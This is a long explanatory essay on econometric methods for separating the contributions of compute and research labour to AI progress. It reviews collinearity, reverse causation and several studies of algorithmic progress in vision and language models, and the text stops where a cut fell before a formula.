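Suppose we have eleven annual observations, compute follows its trend exactly, and labour is typically 12% above or below its trend. The correlation between the two inputs is then about 0.99. If chance moves output by about 10% in a typical year, the standard error on labour's elasticity is 0.26, compared with 0.04 if the inputs were uncorrelated, so an analyst could not tell the true elasticity of 0.30 from zero. Matching the precision of uncorrelated inputs would take 50 times as many observations, or 550 years of data.

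Collinearity does not bias the estimates, and the combined effect of the inputs remains easy to measure. We can therefore forecast output quite well without knowing how much each input contributes, as long as compute and labour keep growing in the same proportions. When the estimate for labour is too high, the estimate for compute is usually too low, so the errors offset each other.

Besiroglu and colleagues collected earlier estimates of idea production functions, mostly from patents and national data. The elasticity of research input ranges from 0.10 to 0.85, and the exponent on existing knowledge from 0.02 to 1.44. Collinearity may explain some of the spread, but the studies also cover different countries and use different models. These ranges are too wide for anyone to choose parameters for AI research from them with much confidence.

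### Measurement error and lags

Random errors in measuring an input usually pull its estimated elasticity towards zero, and collinearity makes this much worse. Suppose the headcounts in the example are typically off by 12%. In a regression on labour alone, these errors lower the coefficient by only about 2%, because they are tiny compared with labour's 14-fold rise over the decade.

In a regression with both inputs, the coefficient on labour depends only on labour's departures from its trend, which are also about 12%. Half of the variation in the measured departures is therefore error, and the estimated elasticity of labour falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Compute's estimate rises from 0.15 to 0.18 because it picks up some of the effect of labour that the headcounts miss. The analyst would conclude that compute matters slightly more than labour, when labour's true elasticity is twice compute's. Errors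 of this size are plausible in company headcounts that include sales staff or in author lists that include people who barely contributed.

The delay between research inputs and results causes a similar problem. A paper published this year may rest on experiments from last year, and a new doctoral student may need several years to produce anything. If growth is steady, using the wrong year's compute does no harm, because compute from a year earlier is always lower by the same factor and the constant in the equation absorbs the difference. For the same reason, we cannot learn the true lag from such data. An analyst who uses year-to-year changes to avoid spurious regression needs to know the lag, because otherwise they will match an unusually large purchase of chips with the wrong year's results. Granger and Newbold complained that economic theories rarely specify the lag, and that it need not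 be a whole number of the intervals between observations.

### Reverse causation

Success also attracts money and staff. Suppose a surprising discovery raises the invented field's output by 10% in one year and draws in 12% more researchers than usual. The newcomers add about 3.5% to output, but the regression cannot separate their contribution from the discovery's. If labour departs from its trend only for this reason, the regression will estimate an elasticity of about 1.1 instead of the true 0.30.

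Economists call this simultaneity and usually trace its analysis to a 1944 article by Jacob Marschak and William Andrews. It applies to any organisation that chooses its inputs. The textbook chapter *Production Functions and Productivity* explains that a company knows something about its own productivity when it decides how much labour and equipment to use. A company may therefore use more of both because it is productive. *Production Functions*, by Griliches and Mairesse, reviews the many criticisms made on these grounds of the work of Paul Douglas, for whom the Cobb-Douglas function is partly named.

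Checking whether computing power or progress came first does not rule out reverse causation, because money can arrive before the success that attracted it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies pay for their research largely with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect. If investors correctly foresee a breakthrough and fund a larger computing cluster the year before, the cluster will precede the breakthrough even if it contributed nothing.

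Simultaneity can also bias an estimate downward. A manager may assign more people to a project because it is going badly, which makes labour look useless or even harmful. Without knowing how people allocate resources, we can't say whether simultaneity makes an estimate too high or too low.

### Unobserved technical change

Output may also rise for reasons that no input series measures, such as better programming tools or cheaper data. Suppose these add 10% a year to the invented field's output. The regression on compute alone then gives an elasticity of 0.28 instead of 0.21, and the one on labour alone gives 1.46 instead of 1.09. An analyst can add a time trend to represent such improvements, but the trend is collinear with any input that grows steadily. With perfectly steady growth, a trend of 33% a year and elasticities of zero would have fitted the original example as well as the true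 values.

The same problem affects the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily compute replaces researchers. In 1978 the economists Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez showed that data on output, inputs and prices over time cannot separate this elasticity from technical change that favours one input without some assumption about how technology changes. If AI companies use more compute per researcher every year, they may be replacing people with chips because chips have become cheaper. Or they may have adopted methods that need more compute, in which case the two inputs could be strong complements.

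### Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil and colleagues test how much one can learn despite these problems by comparing four methods, all based on an idea production function with a single research input. The main quantity they estimate is the return to research, *r*, which is γ/(1 − θ) in the notation used here. If research input grows steadily by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by *r*% a year.

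The first method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of the input. The second is a regression in logarithms, which requires output to rise in every period because the logarithm of zero or negative growth is undefined. It therefore can't be used for American productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983.

The third method, maximum likelihood, starts with an explicit model of luck, including occasional large jumps, and finds the parameters that make the observed history most probable. It makes the best use of plentiful data but can mislead if the model of luck is wrong. The fourth method, which is Bayesian, starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. It gives an answer even from a single observation, but that answer depends partly on the starting range.

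Erdil and colleagues first applied maximum likelihood to Bloom, Jones and colleagues' data on the American economy. Research input and productivity have a correlation of 0.974 over 67 years, which leaves the equivalent of about three independent observations for estimating γ and θ separately. The estimate of γ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. The estimate of the ratio *r* is much more precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, but only if we assume that γ is positive.

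A test of whether research input has any effect gave a *p*-value of 0.13, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 13% of the time if the true effect were zero. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that more researchers raised American productivity. I think almost everyone would still believe that research raises productivity, but they would need reasons beyond these two series.

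Erdil and colleagues got a better result from computer chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes by having versions play each other. The researchers measured output with 255 measurements, from 2013 to 2024, of how efficiently the program uses computing time. They measured input by the number of tests completed each day, which is closer to experimental compute than to labour. The number of tests went up and down while efficiency mostly rose, so collinearity was much weaker than in the American data.

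Erdil and colleagues estimate that γ is 0.39 (standard error 0.08), which implies that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%. They estimate that *r* is 0.83 (standard error 0.15). Simply dividing the growth rates would have given an *r* of 2.4, almost three times as much. Research input has a statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.004), and a model that includes it predicts the last fifth of the data slightly better than one without it. But developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

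They had only one average rate of progress for each of four other kinds of software, and they measured research input by counting authors. The table gives their central Bayesian estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, and linear programming finds the best allocation of resources under constraints.

| Domain | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Return to research, *r* | Elasticity of research input, γ |
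|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 2.14 (0.39–11.31) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) |

The intervals for γ are too wide to be of much use. For computer vision, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 22% at the low end of the interval and 65-fold at the high end. The intervals for *r* are narrower because the ratio of two growth rates gives some information about *r*.

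Even these intervals leave out several sources of uncertainty. Author counts omit compute, which probably makes the return to researchers look too high, as it did in the invented field. The rates of progress are also rough. To estimate the rate for SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law with a paper's claim that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. They also stress that one cannot tell from a single observation whether the model itself is wrong.

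### Remedies and their assumptions

To separate the effects of compute and labour, an analyst must find data in which the two vary independently, add information from outside the data or run an experiment, because better statistical methods cannot create independent variation.

One way to separate the effects of compute and labour is to compare papers from the same year, as Besiroglu and colleagues do with year effects. This removes shared trends, and compute and labour are much less correlated across papers than over time. But the comparison isolates the effect of compute only if teams with more compute have no other advantages, or if the analyst has measured those advantages. This is a demanding assumption, because the best-equipped laboratories can also hire the strongest researchers and may have better data and engineering support.

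Following the same team over time would remove the effect of its permanent advantages, but it can also remove most of the useful variation. Griliches and Mairesse (1981), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, studied 133 large American companies between 1966 and 1977. Companies that did more research were clearly more productive than others, but within each company over time the relationship almost vanished. Either the comparison between companies had exaggerated the effect of research, or too little independent variation remained within each company to detect it. They thought the relationship had weakened partly because of collinearity with the time trend. In their later review, they warned that economists trying to avoid simultaneity had used smaller and smaller parts of their data, which made other problems worse.

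Douglas and Verstyuk used cost shares for their exponents, which avoids the regression. A company that minimizes its costs spends on compute and staff in proportion to their elasticities, since otherwise it could gain by moving money between them. In the invented field, such a company would spend one third of its budget on compute and two thirds on labour. These shares give only the ratio of the exponents, 1 to 2, but we can find their sizes from output's growth. The average growth of the inputs, weighted by the shares, is 0.637 a year, and output grows by 0.287. Dividing output growth by input growth gives 0.45 as the sum of the exponents, which splits into the correct 0.15 for compute and 0.30 for labour.

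The method requires companies to know what each input is worth and to adjust their budgets freely. Its last step also requires that no unobserved technical change adds to output. Cunningham and colleagues argue that budgets are informative even when companies misjudge the value of compute, because they reflect what the companies believe. That is true, but if the whole industry overestimates the value of compute, its budgets will reflect the same error.

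The choice of industry matters even more. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for between 59% and 75% of research spending at leading AI companies, and use 67%. Douglas and Verstyuk's 20% comes from the research industry as a whole. Under the same theory, compute matters twice as much as labour if its share is 67%, but only a quarter as much if its share is 20%.

Ho and Whitfill combine their 67% share for compute with data on OpenAI since late 2022. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled each year. These figures imply an *r* of about 0.96. But Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, which would raise *r* to about 1.07. The difference matters because many models predict runaway progress from fully automated research only if *r* exceeds 1. Ho and Whitfill point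 out that if compute stays fixed while AI systems multiply the labour, only labour's third of the return counts, which puts all their estimates below 1.

Whitfill and Wu use changes in relative prices to estimate how readily companies replace one input with the other. This can work if the price changes are unrelated to the companies' own research methods.

A natural experiment needs an outside event that changes one input and affects results only through that input. For AI, one might compare laboratories that received their chips on time with laboratories whose deliveries were delayed by a factory fire. The delays would have to be unrelated to the quality of the laboratories. The delayed laboratories would also have to keep their best researchers while they waited, or the comparison would mix the effects of compute and labour. Erdil and colleagues looked for an event or variable of this kind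 for chess and found none that had enough data and was clearly more believable than assuming no reverse causation. Such methods also tend to make estimates noisier, so an event that changes the input only slightly is of little help.

Randomisation removes the link between a team's quality and its resources. Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute across teams. The experiment would have to be large, because with the invented field's elasticity of 0.15, doubling a team's compute raises its output by only 11%. If the output of otherwise similar teams commonly differs by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, an experiment would need roughly 360 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Giving one group ten times as much compute as the other would reduce this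 to about 33 teams per group, but few organisations could afford that at the scale of the largest models.

Even a well-run trial measures what extra compute does for one team, which may differ from its effect on the whole field. The trial will understate the benefit to the field if published discoveries also help teams in the other group, and overstate it if extra compute merely helps a team reach a result before its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cutting the cost of a trial by using AI systems in place of human staff. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This avoids collinearity because managers can be asked about a change in one input with the other held fixed, but it relies on them judging correctly what they would achieve with resources they have never had.

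## How well compute alone predicts results across papers and subfields

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) compared individual papers instead of annual totals to study how closely results follow computing power in five subfields: image classification, object detection (finding and labelling each object in a picture), question answering, named-entity recognition (marking the people, places and organisations in a text) and machine translation.

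Thompson and colleagues searched arXiv for the names of tasks and benchmarks, read 1,058 papers and cross-checked the results with Papers With Code. Many papers gave no details of their computing. The 127 ImageNet papers described 166 models, of which 62 had a figure for the amount of calculation and 43 had usable details of the hardware. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, only 3 of 91 models had a usable figure, so the team left it out. Researchers may be more likely to report compute when their models are unusually efficient or unusually large, so the models that could be analysed may not be typical.

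Because reporting was patchy, they used two measures of compute. Compute per pass is the amount of calculation needed to run the network once on one example. It ignores the length of training, so a network trained for ten days gets the same figure as an identical one trained for one day. Hardware burden is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and by the running time. This is closer to training compute, but it counts a processor's full capacity even when the software leaves part of it idle.

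For compute per pass, they had 51 ImageNet models and estimated

$$\log_{10}(\text{error}) = -0.51 - 0.11\,\log_{10} C$$

where *C* is relative to AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. A model with ten times the compute per pass has an error rate about 22% lower on average. Halving the error takes about 500 times the compute, with a 95% interval from about 130 to 15,000 times. R² is 0.43.

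Besiroglu and colleagues cite this paper for their figure of 71%, but the 2020 version gives 43%, or 55% when the regression also includes the year. The 71% probably comes from a later version. Both 43% and 71% could be right, because R² depends heavily on how much compute varies within the sample. If the slope and scatter stayed the same as in the 2020 regression, doubling the spread of compute on a logarithmic scale would raise R² from 43% to 75%, and halving it would lower R² to 16%.

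In an Alignment Forum discussion, *Preprint The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, a critic attacked the paper's 2020 version for ignoring earlier research on scaling laws. According to the critic, a July 2022 revision acknowledges that research and defends a very different approach. In scaling research, one team usually trains the same kind of model at many sizes, whereas Thompson and colleagues compared models from different teams, whose methods, data and skill also varied. Their slope is therefore useful for predicting a published result from its compute, but less reliable for predicting how much a given team would gain from more compute.

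### Differences between subfields

Outside image classification, few papers reported enough to calculate compute per pass, so Thompson and colleagues compared the subfields by hardware burden.

| Task and benchmark | Models | Slope | R² | Fall in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 13 | −0.07 | 0.45 | 15% |
| Object detection (MS COCO) | 33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 5% |
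| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1) | 16 | −0.13 | 0.68 | 26% |
| Named-entity recognition (CoNLL 2003) | 13 | −0.02 | 0.42 | 5% |
| English–French translation (WMT 2014) | 13 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 5% |

Compute predicts results best in question answering (R² = 0.68) and worst in object detection (R² = 0.29), but the samples are too small to rank the subfields reliably. The difference between these two values is not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval for the ImageNet R² runs from about 0.04 to 0.80 by a standard approximation.

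Some of the variation in R² probably comes from the range of compute in each sample. In the most extreme case, English–German translation, Thompson and colleagues had 13 models but found no strong relationship between compute and performance, because the models had all used similar amounts of compute. R² also depends on how much methods vary within a subfield. It will be high if every team uses much the same network, because compute is then the main difference between papers, and lower if teams use many different designs, which make the same effect of compute harder to see.

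The slopes differ by more than chance can explain, at least between question answering and object detection. The error measures may explain part of the difference. Researchers score translations with BLEU, which measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human's. Since a sentence has many good translations, even a human translator may not get a perfect score, and part of the measured error can never disappear. If the lowest possible error is 40%, a fall from 60% to 54% removes only 10% of the measured error but 30% of the avoidable error. A shallow slope on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

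A high R² can also occur with a shallow slope. Compute explains slightly more of the variance in translation than in image classification, but a tenfold increase in compute reduces the measured error in translation by only a third as much as in image classification.

### Adding the year to the regression

Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to their main ImageNet regression to account for better algorithms. The error rate fell by about 9% a year at a given level of compute, so about three years of progress reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

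The slope on compute stayed at −0.11. By the formula for omitted inputs, this could only happen if compute per pass and the year were almost unrelated in this sample. That is surprising, because training compute rose enormously over the period. But compute per pass misses much of that growth, since it leaves out longer training runs and larger datasets, and the regression therefore avoids most of the collinearity between compute and time.

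Thompson and colleagues also used their slopes to project future costs. On their more optimistic projection, cutting the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that deep learning would need much more efficient methods. The projection is now mainly of historical interest because it extrapolated from compute alone. Their own time trend implies that better algorithms could cut the compute needed by a factor of 100,000 in about 15 years if progress continued at the same rate.

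### Compute and calendar time in computer vision

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's ImageNet score had halved every 16 months. Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the chosen score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates a halving time of 7.7 months for 60% accuracy but only 0.67 months for 88%. Early methods might never have reached 88% with any realistic amount of compute, so this approach attributes almost all of the progress to better algorithms.

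Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one equation to 124 ImageNet models, using an extended version of Thompson's dataset. Apart from random error, it is

$$P = \sigma(a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 \log C)\times\sigma(b_0 + b_1 t + b_2\log D)$$

Here *P* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, *D* is the number of training images and *t* is the number of years since 2012. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because the two terms are multiplied, a model trained with too little compute or too few images stays inaccurate however much it has of the other.

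The time coefficients measure algorithmic progress, which is how much accuracy improves each year with compute and data held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that $a_1$ is 0.159 and $a_2$ is 0.154. One year of algorithmic progress therefore improves accuracy about as much as a 2.8-fold increase in compute. Their estimate of $b_1$, 0.019, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they found no clear evidence that newer methods made better use of a given number of images.

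The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved every 9 months on average, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months, based on repeating the estimation on many random resamples of the data. This means that better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of between about 10 and 1.4 each year.

Compute rose over the same years as algorithms improved, so Erdil and Besiroglu relied on differences in compute among models from similar dates to separate the two effects. With only 124 models, these differences were too limited to give stable estimates. They therefore assumed in advance that each coefficient was probably close to zero, while allowing the data to shift the estimates. Without this assumption, about 5% of the resampled datasets gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. When two inputs rise together, however, the assumption tends to split the credit between them, whatever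 their true effects. They also assumed a constant pace of algorithmic progress because they had too few early models to estimate a separate rate for each year.

### Dividing the credit for a better model

Even with known coefficients, there is no single obvious way to divide an improvement between compute and algorithms. Suppose an old model is 60% accurate. More compute alone would raise its accuracy to 70%, better algorithms alone to 75%, and both together to 80%. If we count the gain from compute first, compute and algorithms each add 10 points, but if we count algorithms first, they add 15 points and compute adds 5.

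Erdil and Besiroglu average over all possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. In the example, compute gets 7.5 points and algorithms 12.5. They applied it to pairs of well-known vision models:

| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

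Across all the pairs compared, algorithms account for roughly 25% to 70% of the improvement and compute for 30% to 55%. Algorithms contributed more in the early years and compute more later. These are shares of a particular past improvement, so they depend on how much compute grew over that period. If AlexNet's successors had used no more compute than AlexNet did, algorithms would have accounted for all of the improvement, even though adding compute would have helped just as much.

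### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar method to text. They collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, of which 231 had all the details they needed. Compute varied by more than eight orders of magnitude. To stop a few papers from dominating the results, they used at most three models from each paper.

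Their measure of performance is the loss, *L*, which is lower when a model predicts text more accurately. Their preferred equation has the form

$$L = c_1 N^{-p}\,e^{-p't} + c_2 D^{-d}\,e^{-d't}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is time in years. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the benchmark. Larger models and more text reduce the loss through *p* and *d*, while $p'$ and $d'$ measure how much the loss falls each year at a fixed size.

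| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| *p′*, annual progress in using parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| *d*, training text | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| *d′*, annual progress in using text | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

By these estimates, a year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as using 1.06 times as many parameters and 2.46 times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text (*N* × *D*), so a year of progress is equivalent to about 2.6 times the compute. This is close to the published central estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

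Each annual coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but their errors tend to offset each other. The data can therefore support an estimate of the overall rate of progress, but they don't show whether newer methods made better use of parameters or of text.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each on models not used to fit it. Their preferred version has an R² of about 0.91 on these models. Several other versions predict nearly as well, and combining the best ten widens the interval for the halving time to 1.5–17.6 months. Ho and colleagues are less sure how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from larger models, because researchers tended to introduce both at the same time.

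Extrapolating the central estimate from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Training compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounts for a little under two thirds of the combined gain, measured in logarithms. No two models in the data show a reduction as large as 22,000-fold, so this figure depends on multiplying many smaller gains. It also assumes that an innovation reduces the compute needed by the same proportion in small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) rejects this assumption on the basis of training experiments.

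Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement between pairs of language models to larger models and datasets, and the remaining 5% to 40% to algorithms. Algorithms appear to matter much less here than in the vision results, partly because Erdil and Besiroglu counted data separately from compute in the vision study. The gap is smaller when data and compute are combined. Together they account for 58% of the improvement in vision from AlexNet to ViT-e, and 78% of the improvement in language from a simple 2012 network to Gopher, a large 2021 model.

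### Estimates since 2025

All these studies estimate the effect of compute from models that also differ in their algorithms. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the researchers estimated it from models that share the same algorithms. They began by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms, *q*:

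$$\text{capability} = k\log C + q$$

To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains four models of different sizes, trained with the same data and methods, so differences in capability within a family should reflect compute. They then subtracted the effect of compute from the capability of the leading models and measured how fast the remainder, *q*, rose over time. Estimating *k* within families avoids the collinearity between compute and time, but the estimate relies on twelve models from one company.

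The average *k* is 0.168 and *q* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This estimate is very sensitive to *k*. With a smaller *k*, more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms, and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute. The original Llama family implies a fivefold reduction a year, Llama 2 fourfold, and Llama 3.1 twentyfold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

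| Study | Subject | Annual saving in compute | 95% interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Vision, compute per pass | about 2.2-fold | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Vision | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, basic training | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |

The newest estimate covers a broader set of improvements than the earlier ones, and its range includes all their central estimates, so it does not show that algorithmic progress has doubled in speed. The 2024 study measured only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 2025 estimate also covers later stages of training, including those that produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues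 collected in 2026 are likewise higher for the whole process than for basic training.

Ho and colleagues estimate that leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. By these estimates, compute and algorithms contributed about equally, but the plausible range for algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine tenths of the progress. The evidence therefore suggests that both contributed substantially, but it doesn't show which contributed more.

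### Why the algorithmic residual does not measure labour

These studies measure algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement that remains after accounting for the compute and data behind each model. This residual includes the effects of anything else that changed over time. None of the studies includes a measure of research labour, so their split between compute and algorithms does not show how much progress came from machines and how much came from people.

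Some of those changes were not algorithmic. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text. They also calculate that longer context (the amount of preceding text a model can use) could have reduced the loss each year by 10% to 60% of the reduction they measured from algorithmic progress. In the 2025 study, benchmark scores may depend on how much compute a model uses to answer, which training compute excludes. If newer models use more compute on each question, part of the improvement that the equation attributes to algorithms is due to compute.

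Even genuine algorithmic improvements require compute to discover. Thompson and colleagues raised this possibility when they interpreted their time trend. In neural architecture search, for example, a program tries many network designs and keeps the ones that work best. This can produce an efficient network, but it requires training many others. Anyone who looks only at the final model will see that it saves compute but miss the compute researchers used to find it.

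Better rules for choosing a model's size are another example. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of many sizes and found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on scale. The discovery took both researchers and experimental compute, and we cannot work out from the saving alone how much each contributed.

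The idea production function makes the problem explicit. If performance depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the growth of the product is

$$g = g_T + \frac{\gamma\,g_S + \beta\,g_C}{1-\theta}$$

where $g_T$ is the growth rate of training compute and $g_C$ now covers only experimental compute. The studies of compute and calendar time estimate the whole fraction as one number. Labour's contribution is only the part that contains γ.

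Suppose that training and experimental compute both grow 4-fold a year, research labour grows 1.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold. Algorithms then account for 42% of the total growth, but labour's share depends on the relative sizes of γ and β:

| γ relative to β | Labour's share of total growth | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| β is zero | 42% | 58% |
| γ is twice β | 17% | 83% |
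| γ equals β | 11% | 89% |
| γ is zero | 0% | 100% |

The second row uses the weights that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gave to researchers and experimental compute. All four rows fit the same model scores, dates and training compute equally well.

The compute term may also include labour. Engineers have to make thousands of chips work together before anyone can train a model on them, but the equations count the resulting increase in training compute entirely as a contribution from compute. The algorithmic residual is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what people contributed.

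A time trend also cannot predict the effect of hiring. In the equations of Erdil and Besiroglu and of Ho and colleagues, algorithms improve at the same rate whether the number of researchers doubles or falls to zero. To estimate the effect of labour, an analyst needs data on who did the research, as well as its publication date and compute.

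## How Besiroglu's paper-level dataset measures compute and researcher skill

Besiroglu and colleagues assembled this information for two computer vision tasks, image classification on ImageNet and object detection on MS COCO. For each paper, they recorded the best model's accuracy, estimated its training compute and inferred the authors' skill from their earlier careers. The study later appeared in the journal Research Policy, according to Research Professional News' *MIT experts expect to see an increase in researcher productivity*. The preprint explains how the team built each measure.

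### Which papers are in the sample

Besiroglu and colleagues started with 46 papers from Thompson's dataset, then searched arXiv and Papers With Code for others that presented a model for either task since 2012. They looked up how each team had trained and tested its model, and dropped models from the original dataset if they couldn't find these details. Their regressions include two of the details: whether the model learned from images outside the benchmark's training set, which can raise accuracy without any new idea, and whether the model was a new implementation of earlier work.

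The dataset includes only the best model from each paper. This prevents a paper with many models from dominating the results, but it also discards useful comparisons. Some papers present the same network in several sizes, with the same authors and mostly the same methods. Comparing those versions would have helped to show how compute affects performance when researcher skill stays fixed.

The paper reports 151 models from 2012 to 2021 in its main text and 148 in an appendix. Its regressions use 136 models: 96 for image classification and 40 for object detection. The paper doesn't explain the differences. Some of them could come from missing data on authors or from the progress measure, which has no usable value for a model that fails to beat its baseline.

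The dataset can include only papers that report enough to calculate compute, and many don't, although Besiroglu and colleagues write in their introduction that it covers "the entire universe of papers" on the two tasks. Of the 95 MS COCO models that Thompson and colleagues had found, 27 had a figure for compute per pass, 33 had one for hardware burden and 11 had both, so 49 had at least one. For ImageNet, 70 of the 166 models had at least one.

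Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the papers with usable data may be unusual. They suspect that these papers use more compute than average, and that teams paying for expensive training runs work harder to make them efficient. Both effects would make compute look more productive than it is for a typical team. They expect the bias to be small because leading conferences ask for hardware details and most teams train their models with similar open-source software. They add that running training efficiently takes expertise, so the skill estimates may also be too high, which would partly offset the bias when comparing skill with compute.

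The argument about conferences is weak because its example is a checklist from NeurIPS 2021, and the sample ends in 2021. Similar software is a better reason to think that efficiency varies little, but it doesn't show that papers that report compute resemble those that don't.

Selective publication could bias the estimates the other way, a possibility that Besiroglu and colleagues do not discuss. If researchers rarely publish a model unless it clearly improves on earlier results, a team with little compute needs an unusually good idea to get into the dataset, while a team with a lot of compute can get in with an ordinary one. The published low-compute papers will then have better ideas than low-compute projects in general, so the gap in results between teams with more and less compute will look too small. The gap between more and less skilled teams will look too small for the same reason.

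### How they estimated training compute

Few papers state their training compute directly, so Besiroglu and colleagues calculated it in two ways and averaged the results where they could use both. The first method counts the operations in the network:

$$\text{training compute} = 3 \times \text{FLOP per forward pass} \times \text{examples} \times \text{epochs}$$

A forward pass is one run of the network on one example, and an epoch covers every example in the training set once. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass plus a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the network and takes about twice as much computation.

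The second method starts from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{seconds} \times \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the software achieves. Papers rarely report it, and Besiroglu and colleagues say 30% is often a reasonable assumption.

An invented network might need 4 billion FLOP per forward pass and train for 90 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The first method gives 3 × 4 billion × 1.28 million × 90, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the paper also reports that training took two days on five Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics chips, each with a peak speed of about 10.6 trillion FLOP per second, the second method gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The estimates differ by a factor of two, perhaps because the chips ran at 15% of their peak speed instead of the assumed 30%.

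Besiroglu and colleagues argue that errors of this size hardly matter when compute varies so widely between papers. The argument is good for image classification, where compute spans four orders of magnitude, but weaker for object detection, where it spans two. If models are spread evenly over each range on a logarithmic scale and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, random error lowers the estimated elasticity of compute by about 6% in image classification and 21% in object detection. The reduction is larger in a regression with year effects, because compute varies less among papers from the same year but the errors are just as large.

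The formulas count only the compute used in the final training run. Besiroglu and colleagues say that leaving out trial runs is harmless if those runs always use the same multiple of the final run's compute, but they say they don't know whether larger runs involve proportionally more trials.

If compute spent on trials doesn't grow in proportion to final-run compute, leaving it out biases the estimated elasticity up or down. Suppose the true elasticity of total compute is 0.20. If teams with ten times the final-run compute use only five times as much in total, because they can't afford many trials at that size, a regression on final-run compute will give 0.14. If they use twenty times as much in total, it will give 0.26.

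Pre-training raises a similar problem. Many object detectors start from a network already trained to classify images, and that training may have used a lot of compute. The regressions include a yes-or-no marker for models that learned from extra data in this way, but the marker doesn't distinguish a small earlier run from a huge one. The paper's description of its compute formulas also doesn't specify whether the total includes the earlier run.

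### From accuracy to technical progress

The idea production function needs a measure of technology that can grow without limit, but accuracy stops at 100%. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore assume that accuracy, *P*, depends on an unobserved level of technology, *A*, through a logistic curve:

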